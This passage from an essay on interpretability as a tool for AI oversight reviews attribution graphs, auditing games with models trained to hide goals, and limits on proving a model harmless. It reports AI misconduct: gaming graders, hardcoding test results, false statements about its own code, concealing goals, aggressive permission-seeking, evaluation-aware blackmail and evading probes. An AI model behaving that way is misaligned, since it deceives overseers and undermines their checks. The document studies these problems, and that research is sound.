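4. A program calculates how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activation by the weight between them.
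5. The program removes features and connections with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and lowers the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%.
6. People label the remaining features, mostly from text examples, and group the ones that play similar roles.
7. They test the resulting story by changing features in the original model.

The graphs for the zebra would show that ears contribute +1 to the output in network A and −1 in network B, which the pictures could not show.

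Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". It could have identified the state as Texas and then recalled the capital, or it could simply have learned to associate the two cities. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), discussing a medical example from the same study, points out that a list of active features cannot settle such a question, because it doesn't show which features activate which others. The graph for the Dallas question contained both a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

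To test the two-step path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found using a question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which a direct association between Dallas and Austin could not have produced. According to *ADAG* (2026), Arora and colleagues found very similar steps in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In both cases, people had to interpret the graphs by hand, which *ADAG* tries to automate.

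### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Arithmetic is a good test of the method because everyone knows the usual procedure and researchers can try a feature on every possible problem. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", it correctly answered 95. They found several paths operating in parallel.

When the model adds 36 and 59, a low-precision path estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. A separate path handles only the last digits, where features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The two results combine to give 95, the only number between 87 and 97 that ends in 5.

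The last-digit path uses what the researchers call lookup table features, each of which responds to a particular combination, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. This extra step is needed because a feature that adds one input from each number, and fires when the total is positive, cannot detect "sum is 5" in a single step. Suppose it receives p(x) from the first number and q(y) from the second. If it fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, then p(1) + q(4) and p(2) + q(3) are both positive. Their sum equals [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)], so at least one of those brackets is positive, and the feature also fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

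Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got its answer. It described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and add the tens. They computed a graph for the answer it had given in this conversation and found the same features as before. They think the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through a separate effect of training on its weights. The model gave this account after answering, so the case doesn't show that reasoning written before an answer is equally unreliable.

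The interventions support the researchers' account over the model's. When the researchers suppressed the last-digit features for either number, the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact, although in the school method the tens digit depends on the carry from the last digits. Suppressing the features for the size of the numbers did not affect the last-digit path.

The explanation correctly predicted which digit would change, but was less successful at predicting the exact answers. With the "ends in 6" features suppressed, the model answered 98, which keeps the first digit and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 = 18 does. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91.

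A stronger test came from text that didn't look like arithmetic. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. Volume 36 appeared 36 years after 1959, so the model could get the last digit of the year by adding 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The explanation they had found on arithmetic problems correctly predicted the effect of an intervention on a citation.

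The case also shows how unreliable labels can be without such tests. Ameisen and colleagues, working only from text examples, had thought a feature for "6 plus 9" represented "the sum ends in 5" because of the text that followed it. They found such mistakes by plotting each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can make an equivalent plot for a feature that seems to represent refusing a request, and the researchers expect labels for such features to be much less precise.

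### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they say they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They published successful cases, which they call a biased sample, so an overseer should not expect the method to usually work as well as it did in the addition study.

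The replacement model is one source of doubt. Before any error nodes were added, the largest one for a small 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original in only half of a set of test cases, which the original had got right without being very confident. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features failed to reproduce about 22% of the neurons' output by the researchers' error measure. Error nodes make up this difference on a given prompt, but nobody can interpret them or trace where they come from. When Ameisen and colleagues tried a request for malware written in scrambled letters, the model refused, but they could not find out why because almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error node. An overseer would probably care more about strange inputs like this one than about sums.

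A replacement model can also match the original model's output on one prompt without reaching it in the same way. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the original and replacement models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers. The tests of individual explanations are also rough. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, often by setting them to the negative of their normal values. They then reported the range of layers where the change had the greatest effect, which makes an explanation easier to confirm than if they had fixed the layers in advance.

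Fixed attention patterns hide another part of the computation. When asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a feature marking the correct option, which was active on option B. It didn't show how the model had identified the correct option, which was what the researchers wanted to know.

A graph also includes only active features, which is a problem when a feature's absence matters. Network B answers "yes" to the deckchair because it has stripes and no ears. Since h₂ is 0, the graph would show only stripes leading to "yes", and an overseer might then expect B to answer "yes" to a zebra. By comparing prompts about known and unknown people, Lindsey and colleagues found an important case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar names suppress a feature for being unable to answer. Explaining why the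 model makes up an answer requires knowing why that feature is inactive.

### Several explanations for one small network

Better tools may not be enough to find the correct explanation of each behaviour, because the usual tests may accept more than one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether those tests would identify a single explanation even in a network small enough to search completely. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

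Researchers searched a network that computes XOR for circuits that still gave every correct answer when the rest was deleted, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logical operation, such as AND or OR. The circuits had an average of about 536 interpretations each that were consistent with their activations, for a total of 45,543. These interpretations can describe different procedures. For example, one can compute XOR as "x or y, but not both", or as "x without y, or y without x", and the intermediate steps differ.

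Next, Méloux and colleagues worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for its steps in the network. This test was stricter. If some neurons represent a step, replacing their activations with those from another input should change the output exactly as changing that step would change the algorithm's output. They tried only two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 different ways to fit one or the other to the network.

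As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network was trained on several tasks at once, at least up to four, which gives some reason to hope that large models trained on many tasks have fewer competing interpretations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks should show why.

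Work on language models suggests that the same behaviour can have more than one explanation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a model's size that some of them must produce almost the same output, and a tiny difference won't change the answer if it scores far enough above the alternatives. In Yavuz's experiments, different neurons could often have the same effect. Where patching all 12 neurons changed the answer, two groups with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B and in 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Yavuz judged this by the model's scores and did not check the separate groups by having the model write out its answers.

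Sometimes, though, circuits that look different carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a copying task, where a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" should continue with "D". They used common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits differed in structure, but those found with one kind of word also worked on the other. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to use two different rules, and the tests could distinguish them.

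### Whether any of them will do

Méloux and colleagues discuss one possible reply, that an explanation only has to be useful. If several explanations all predict what the network will do, including after an intervention, it may not matter which one is true. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, for example, posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions about motion, so an engineer can use whichever is more convenient.

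Network C shows how much this reply gets right. Suppose an overseer tests C only on zebras and snowfields, so that stripes and ears always appear together. "C looks for stripes" and "C looks for ears" then both fit every answer. Each corresponds to a one-neuron circuit that reproduces the output, so a preference for small circuits can't decide between them, but interventions can test them. If the overseer removes h₁ while C processes a zebra, the stripes explanation predicts "no", but the answer is still "yes". Removing h₂ refutes the ears explanation in the same way. Only "either is enough" predicts both results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) draws the same lesson from a similar example, and proposes judging an explanation by how well it answers a stated range of questions about interventions.

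This might matter to the overseer in practice, because if she accepted the stripes explanation and disabled h₁ to stop C from answering "yes" to zebras, she would fail.

However, the 159 fits that Méloux and colleagues found had all passed an intervention test. That test changed only the neurons that an explanation matched to its own steps, and used only inputs close to 0 or 1. Two explanations can both pass it and still predict different results when another neuron is changed or the input is 3. So I think the reply is correct only for the kinds of intervention and input that somebody has tested. An explanation that predicts these well is a good guide to similar cases, even if a rival does equally well. But an overseer looks inside a network largely to learn about untested situations, where the choice between rival explanations may matter a great deal.

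### Judging a circuit

Most tests that researchers proposed or used in 2026 rule out some bad explanations, but none shows that an explanation is the only one. *MechRL* (2026) checks whether a circuit contains the parts people had previously identified, whether the behaviour collapses without it, and whether random circuits of the same size fail. The first check works only for behaviour that someone has already explained. Random comparisons are useful but not very demanding, since Yavuz's 12 neurons for capital cities easily passed one.

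*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends the random-weights check that Adebayo and colleagues used on saliency maps. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They deliberately left out a standard statistical correction, and as a result found "activity" related to social emotions.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee, with an algorithm that provably finds a faithful circuit from which no single part can be removed without making it unfaithful. But in network C, tested on zebras and snowfields, h₁ alone and h₂ alone are both such circuits, so the proof does not guarantee that the circuit it finds is the only one.

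A circuit's test results also depend on which connections researchers keep. Many studies select particular connections but then keep every outgoing connection of the selected parts. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists three requirements that an explanation has to balance. It should be faithful to the computation, simple enough for a person to inspect, and useful beyond the examples researchers used to find it. These requirements can conflict. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, a circuit of 79 attention heads preserved about 60% of the model's lead for the right answer. A circuit of 189 heads did better than the intact model, so it also failed to match the model's behaviour, and few people could keep track of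 that many heads.

An overseer who relies on someone else's explanation would also want to know whether a second analyst would reach the same one. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small, an old and well-studied language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Mahale varied seven choices an analyst must make, including what to replace removed activations with and how to score a circuit, using only options from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might include in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires.

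Of the 7,561 analyses that produced a circuit, 48% attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers and 44% to late layers. Two analyses chosen at random led to different statements 73% of the time. Some of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and considered only which layers they pointed to, they disagreed 27% of the time.

These numbers come from one model and one task, and they give every combination of options equal weight, although analysts prefer some to others. They also seem to conflict with Bayat Makou and colleagues' result, because Mahale's circuits differed in what they computed as well as in their structure. This is probably because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the same search method and changed the words, whereas Mahale mostly changed the method. If so, an analyst who repeats a search with new examples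 can learn whether its result is stable, but not whether a colleague using different, equally reasonable settings would have attributed the behaviour to the other end of the network.

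## Can an overseer find a hidden goal by looking inside?

The analyses that Mahale compared all began with a behaviour that anyone could observe, but an overseer who worries about a hidden goal doesn't know which behaviour to explain, or whether there is anything to find. Researchers test how well investigators can do in that position through auditing games, in which they train a language model to pursue a secret goal and ask people or programs that don't know the goal to discover it.

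### A model that plays up to its graders

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, in place of human raters. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that would do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and hide this from its users.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the training worked. A version of Claude 3.5 Haiku was first trained on text that included documents about an invented University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models were said to share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and some were harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further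 training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so. An auditor who notices the model adding chocolate to a banana bread recipe still has to find out why it does this.

Some of the four teams could only question the model (black-box access), while others could also examine its internals (white-box access). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the goal. That count doesn't show how much the tools for examining the internals contributed because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, earlier successes at this task depended heavily on access to the training data.

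A follow-up by Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) helps to separate the two. They replaced the human teams with AI agents and gave some of them a sparse autoencoder. The agents could succeed if the autoencoder had learned from the same data as the model, including the documents about the Oxford study, but they failed if its training text left those documents out. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. Training such an autoencoder requires the model's training data, which an overseer could search directly instead.

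### Fifty-six models with secrets

A single model with a single goal is a narrow test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each to show one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. Another is giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

Each behaviour appears in four versions, because the researchers used two methods to teach it and then two methods to train the models not to confess. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. To discourage confessions, the researchers gave some models only examples of evasive answers to imitate, and gave others examples of confessions to avoid as well.

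The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. This is a generous standard, because an overseer would still have to work out which of the ten to believe.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only talk to the target model. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them looked inside the model. Each used another AI model to write many varied prompts for questioning the target in an unusual way, such as giving it raw text to continue, starting its answer for it, or making it write the user's next message. The last method exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic. The target wrote messages as if from users who claimed to work there, which prompted the agent to test how the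 target treated people from different companies.

Five tools used the model's internals, and their average effect depended on the model's training:

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average effect of the internal tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating evasive answers | Up 6.7 points, from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Example conversations | Imitating evasive answers | Almost none |
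| Documents | Also learning to avoid confessions | Down 3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Also learning to avoid confessions | Down 3.8 points |

A tool can lower an investigator's success rate by producing false leads. One of the five tools added a direction to the model's activations that was supposed to make it more honest. The altered models often produced false confessions of misconduct, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%.

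Even accurate evidence did not always help. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder displayed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces the right evidence but the investigator fails to use it. They think more capable agents may narrow the gap.

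Looking inside did sometimes help. One model expresses scepticism about regulating AI, but only when someone raises specific legislation. Conversation alone exposed this in 1 of 16 runs. Adding the sparse autoencoder raised that to 8, because its features for AI governance suggested what to ask about. But two of the black-box tools found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. So for these models, an overseer with time for only one method should usually question the model in as many ways as possible. However, in another auditing game that Sheshadri and colleagues mention, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

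### Simple probes

An overseer who knows exactly what she is looking for can use a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations, and may not need a picture or a list of features. The simplest probe works like one more output neuron, which outputs "yes" if its weighted sum of the activations is positive. To make a probe for harmful intent, an engineer collects harmful and harmless requests, records the activations each produces in some layer, and adjusts only the probe's weights until it separates the two groups.

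In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well such probes and sparse autoencoders detected harmful intent in requests unlike those used for training. According to *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on the work, these requests used new jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get a model to comply with something it should refuse. The team had expected accidental patterns to mislead a classifier less easily if it relied on a few interpretable features, much as a wolf classifier with a feature for muzzles might ignore snow. But the autoencoders did worse than ordinary probes, which also needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

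Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Sparse autoencoders at first seemed promising for tasks such as finding spurious cues and poor-quality data, but simple methods did about as well. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers recall that encouraging results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong method to compare with. One possible reason is that an autoencoder calculates its features from the activations, so the features can't add information and may lose some.

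I don't think these results rule out using autoencoders to look for hidden goals. A probe needs labelled examples, and an overseer can't label examples of a goal she hasn't thought of. TCAV had the same weakness in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, where it helped people who already suspected a cue. An autoencoder's list of features can at least suggest something new, as it did with the model that disliked regulation. Astral Codex Ten adds that if developers penalise a model whenever a probe fires, the model may learn to represent the same concept in a direction the probe doesn't measure.

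### Turning activations into sentences

Newer tools describe activations in words without anyone having to specify what to look for. A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, consists of two language models. The writer receives a list of activations h and produces a short text z. The reader receives only that text and tries to rebuild the activations as r(z). Training adjusts both to minimise the average of

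‖h − r(z)‖².

If the reader has only the text to work from, a text that contains more of what the activations encode should allow a better reconstruction. For the models in the study, the final reconstruction error was 20–40% of the error from always guessing the average activations.

The formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and some early runs degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers prevented this by first training both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. If a description sounds like a train of thought, that is also partly because the models were trained on Claude's guesses. Pictures made with an image generator raise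 the same worry.

To check for a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reader could still rebuild the activations almost as well, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

But the descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has just processed, which anyone can check against the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that wasn't in the passage. Claims were more often right when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. Deleting true claims usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too unreliable to settle whether a particular claim was true. An overseer most wants to know about the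 model's motives, but can't check claims about them against the original text.

Interventions are a stronger check. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, the descriptions suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description. They then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reader and added the difference between the two outputs to Opus's activations. The new rhyme appeared about half the time.

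Perhaps adding anything related to "mouse" simply makes the word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. Opus was asked for an odd number, but its instructions hinted that even numbers would earn a reward. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions of its activations did. When the researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in a description and changed the activations to match, Opus gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction. The edit contained no odd number, so it probably changed something the model's choice depended on. The researchers warn that Opus's behaviour on this prompt was brittle, and they could not reproduce the experiment through the public version of the model.

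### Auditing the same model without its training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to audit the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. When the auditor had a natural language autoencoder and could question the model, it could find the hidden goal without access to the training data. In a typical success, it asked for a recipe, saw that the model had included chocolate, and found descriptions that labelled this as a known bias of reward models. Adding a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It had features for particular preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

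This is the best evidence in these games that looking inside can add to questioning, although the researchers had advantages that an overseer would lack. They knew from earlier work which layer represented the goal. When they used a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual preferences but not reward models. They had also adjusted the automatic grader to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. They did this because the previous grader had overlooked correct reports of this kind, but the change favours the new tool.

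Searching the early training text worked very well too. Agents that could search only this text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the new tool didn't help them. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they assumed the fault came from there.

### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) presents another way to put activations into words, the Jacobian lens. It calculates which words the current activations would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later. It does this without training a second model to write descriptions.

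Let h be the activations at some layer. The lens calculates how a small change in each number in h would affect the final layer's activations, and averages these effects over a thousand prompts to get a table of numbers, J. It then multiplies J by h and converts the result into word scores the way the model converts its final activations. Suppose h has only two numbers, (2, 1), and the averaged effects on three words are (1.5, 0) for "assistant", (1, 0.5) for "reward" and (0.2, 0.6) for "banana". Apart from a rescaling step, the scores are 3, 2.5 and 1, so the lens lists the words in that order.

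The averaging matters because a connection may hold in only one context. In Astral Codex Ten's example, a British writer's mention of "the enemy" during the Napoleonic Wars makes "France" more likely, but the two ideas have no general connection.

When Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Marks and colleagues' model, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of its answers, even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparable model without the hidden goal. An older method, which skips the averaged effects and treats middle-layer activations as if they came from the final layer, found neither word.

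An overseer would have found this harder than the comparison suggests, because the researchers knew the goal and counted two words that described it. Without knowing the goal, she would see those words in a list with "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "prompt". She would do better if she also had a version of the model from before the suspicious training, because she could look for words that appeared only afterwards.

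What the lens reveals can also depend on the subject of the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When the model began answering an ordinary request for a program to check credit card numbers, the lens's list included "fake", "secretly" and "trick". On prompts unrelated to programming, the lens showed no sign of a problem.

As with the descriptions, researchers can intervene to test whether the words reflect something that affects behaviour. In a staged scenario that tempted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to commit blackmail, the lens displayed words such as "fake" and "fictional". Removing the corresponding directions from the activations raised blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs, so the model's recognition of the test had masked some of its willingness to misbehave.

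The lens only covers concepts that a single token can express, and much of a model's computation happens outside the activations it displays. Anthropic reports that Claude could still speak fluently and recall simple facts when researchers blocked the part the lens measures. Gurnee and colleagues therefore warn that a model might carry out well-practised misconduct without any sign of it in the lens.

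### Evidence in system cards

A system card is a developer's description of a model and its tests. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic uses evidence from the model's internals in the sections on covering up wrongdoing and on evaluation awareness. *Section 4b*, a set of outside notes on the card, describes a program that regularly sampled transcripts from the model's training and checked them for sparse autoencoder features linked to deception, distress and cheating for reward.

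In most of the cases described in detail, people could see what the model had done without looking inside it, and used the internal evidence to explain why. For example, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. Anyone who read the program could see that the statement was false. The claim that the model meant to mislead whoever graded its work rested on descriptions from a natural language autoencoder, because nothing the model wrote mentioned a grader.

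Astral Codex Ten recounts a similar case in which Mythos Preview came across the answers to a test, then answered a question correctly but expressed low confidence. A tool that turns activations into text produced a description saying that high confidence would "look suspicious". The low confidence fits that description, but it also fits ordinary uncertainty, and a tool trained to write plausible text might add a motive that isn't in the activations. I'd therefore treat the description as a good reason to investigate further, but as weak evidence of intent.

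Acting on a feature's label is risky. When Mythos Preview was overly aggressive in trying to gain extra permissions on a computer, features labelled as security risks and unsafe code were active. Anthropic suppressed them to prevent the behaviour, but this made the model more aggressive. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that the features had been contributing to thoughts like "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it". The labels did not show whether the features counted for or against the behaviour, as with the two networks that both detected ears.

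The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 produced firmer conclusions because investigators could check them in other ways. Early versions of Opus sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker well before it answered and, in one message, even before the word "vodka" appeared. It still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples, so their explanation no longer depends on trusting the tool.

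In another case, a calculation tool was set up to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer in advance. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for "ends in 91" were already active while Opus processed the question. The descriptions referred to deception only when Opus gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch and had probably not planned to deceive.

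### Planted goals and goals that arise by themselves

The auditing games probably make hidden goals look easier to find than they would be in practice. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their models learned each behaviour from narrow additional training. Earlier research found that such training changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations. A goal that developed gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely.

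The documents used to plant a goal may also give the model words for it. The invented Oxford study was titled *Persistent Systematic Biases in RLHF Reward Models*, so "reward" and "bias" were in the documents that Marks and colleagues' model learned from. In the programming model, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were already prominent after it learned from documents about cheating, before training rewarded it for cheating. The lens may therefore have partly detected what the models had been told about. Nobody writes documents describing a goal that arises by accident, so the model may have no words for it.

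In AuditBench, average success across the tools was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and then imitated evasive answers. It was only 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and had also been trained to avoid confessions. For that harder group, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than conversation alone. Even those models had learned their behaviour from 3,000 deliberate demonstrations.

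The Russian answers are a useful counterexample, because nobody planted that fault and the new tool still helped to explain it. But the investigators started from a transcript with an obvious symptom. A model that concealed its goal well might never produce such a symptom. Natural language autoencoders are too slow to examine everything, since they write about 500 tokens for each position they describe. Examining even a single transcript becomes impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens. An overseer would have to choose which parts of which conversations to examine before she had any reason to suspect them.

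## Can an overseer show that nothing harmful is there?

If an overseer searches a model as well as she can and finds no sign of a hidden goal, she learns much less than if she had found one. Finding neurons that make the model falsify records, and confirming this by switching them off and on, would show that the model contains something harmful, whatever else is in the network. An empty search shows that nothing harmful is there only if she covered everything that matters and would have recognised a problem when she saw it. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, asks how much of a model someone would have to understand before concluding that it contains no mechanism for deception, and whether 90%, 99% or even 99.99% would be enough.

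A search that finds nothing is some evidence that nothing harmful is there, and how strong it is depends on how often the method finds harmful things that are there. Suppose an overseer thinks that 100 out of 1,000 models like the one she is examining have a hidden goal, and that her method never raises a false alarm. If it finds 58% of hidden goals, as the best tool did with the planted goals in AuditBench, it finds nothing in 42 of the 100 models with a hidden goal and in all 900 without one. An empty search therefore lowers the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to 42/942, or about 4.5%. If the method finds only 22% of hidden goals, the average for AuditBench's hardest models, the chance falls only to 8%.

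### Reading a sample of the neurons

Cammarata studied a random sample of 500 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. Suppose an overseer does the same and finds no harmful neurons. By the same rule as for test inputs, she can be 95% confident that at most about 3/500 (0.6%) of the model's neurons are harmful, which could still be about 1,840 neurons.

Small numbers of harmful neurons are very hard to find this way. If there were just one, her sample would have a 1 in 614 chance of including it, and she would have to read 95% of the network for a 95% chance. If there were ten, she would have to read about 79,500 neurons for a 95% chance of reading at least one, which would take about 6,600 hours at five minutes each. Reading all 307,200 would take 25,600 hours, or nearly 13 years of full-time work. GPT-2 XL is also tiny by current standards.

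An overseer could save time by starting with the neurons that most affect an action she fears, such as deleting a log. She would probably find more problems this way than by checking a random sample of the same size, but she would not get a statistical limit on what the other neurons contain.

These calculations also assume that she recognises a harmful neuron whenever she reads about one. If she recognises only half of them, the limit doubles to 1.2%, or about 3,700 neurons. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* pointed out that a dangerous system need not be malicious. It might decide to confine people for their own good, and a search for hatred of humans would find nothing.

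An overseer knows how many neurons a network has, but not how many features there are for sparse autoencoders to extract. When Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, its researchers wrote that they had no estimate of how many existed and didn't know how they would tell if they had found them all. According to Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024), they thought that finding them all might take more computing power than training the model had.

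### Harmless neurons in a harmful combination

Even a complete set of correct labels might not show that a network is harmless. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires together with a neuron for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. An overseer who read about either neuron alone would have no reason to worry.

GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons. One person who spent five minutes reading about each pair would need nearly two million years of full-time work, and could still miss a harmful combination of, say, 20 neurons.

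A combination can do harm only if something later in the network responds to it, so an overseer could ignore most pairs by starting from a dangerous output and tracing the connections backwards. But she would have to know which outputs to start from and which inputs to try. If a harmful combination fires only on inputs she never tries, her traces will not include it.

### What a proof can guarantee

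A mathematical proof could cover situations that nobody has tried. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an understanding of how small networks work to prove how accurate they are.

Their networks take four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and have to output the largest. Each network has one layer with a single attention head. The researchers trained 151 of them, studied one closely, and confirmed that the others worked in the same way. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives a number one smaller, then copies what it attends to. For example, if the two largest numbers in the input are 41 and 40, 41 gets about 77% of the attention given to the two.

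There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove a network's exact accuracy by trying them all, without any understanding of the network. The researchers looked for shorter proofs that use what they had learned about the network. One of these proofs checks only simple inputs, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other number. For the input 5, 9, 41, 20, it checks inputs made up of 41, a final 20, and either 5s or 9s. If the network gets all of those right, the structure of the attention head ensures that it also gets 5, 9, 41, 20 right.

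The shortest proofs avoid checking even these combinations. They treat the attention head as if it followed its main pattern exactly, and assume that everything this leaves out takes whatever values would do the most damage. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, of which these four show the trade-off:

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
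| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation of the network | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for handling sums more precisely | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in all four rows, but the researchers could prove more in some rows than in others. Among short proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was stronger for networks that followed the simple pattern more closely, so a more faithful explanation gave a better proof.

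Small errors are the main obstacle to doing this for larger networks. Suppose an explanation of a network leaves out 100 small effects, each of which shifts the output up or down by 0.1. If their directions are independent and random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. A proof that can't rule out the worst case has to allow for a total of 10. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the head's attention separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the guarantee was worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

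The guarantees also concern average accuracy. A guarantee of 95.3% allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs and doesn't identify them. An overseer who fears one catastrophic action would need a guarantee for every input. Gross and colleagues' method can in principle prove things about any exactly defined property, but nobody has defined "does nothing harmful" as exactly as "outputs the largest number". An overseer also can't test a language model on every input.

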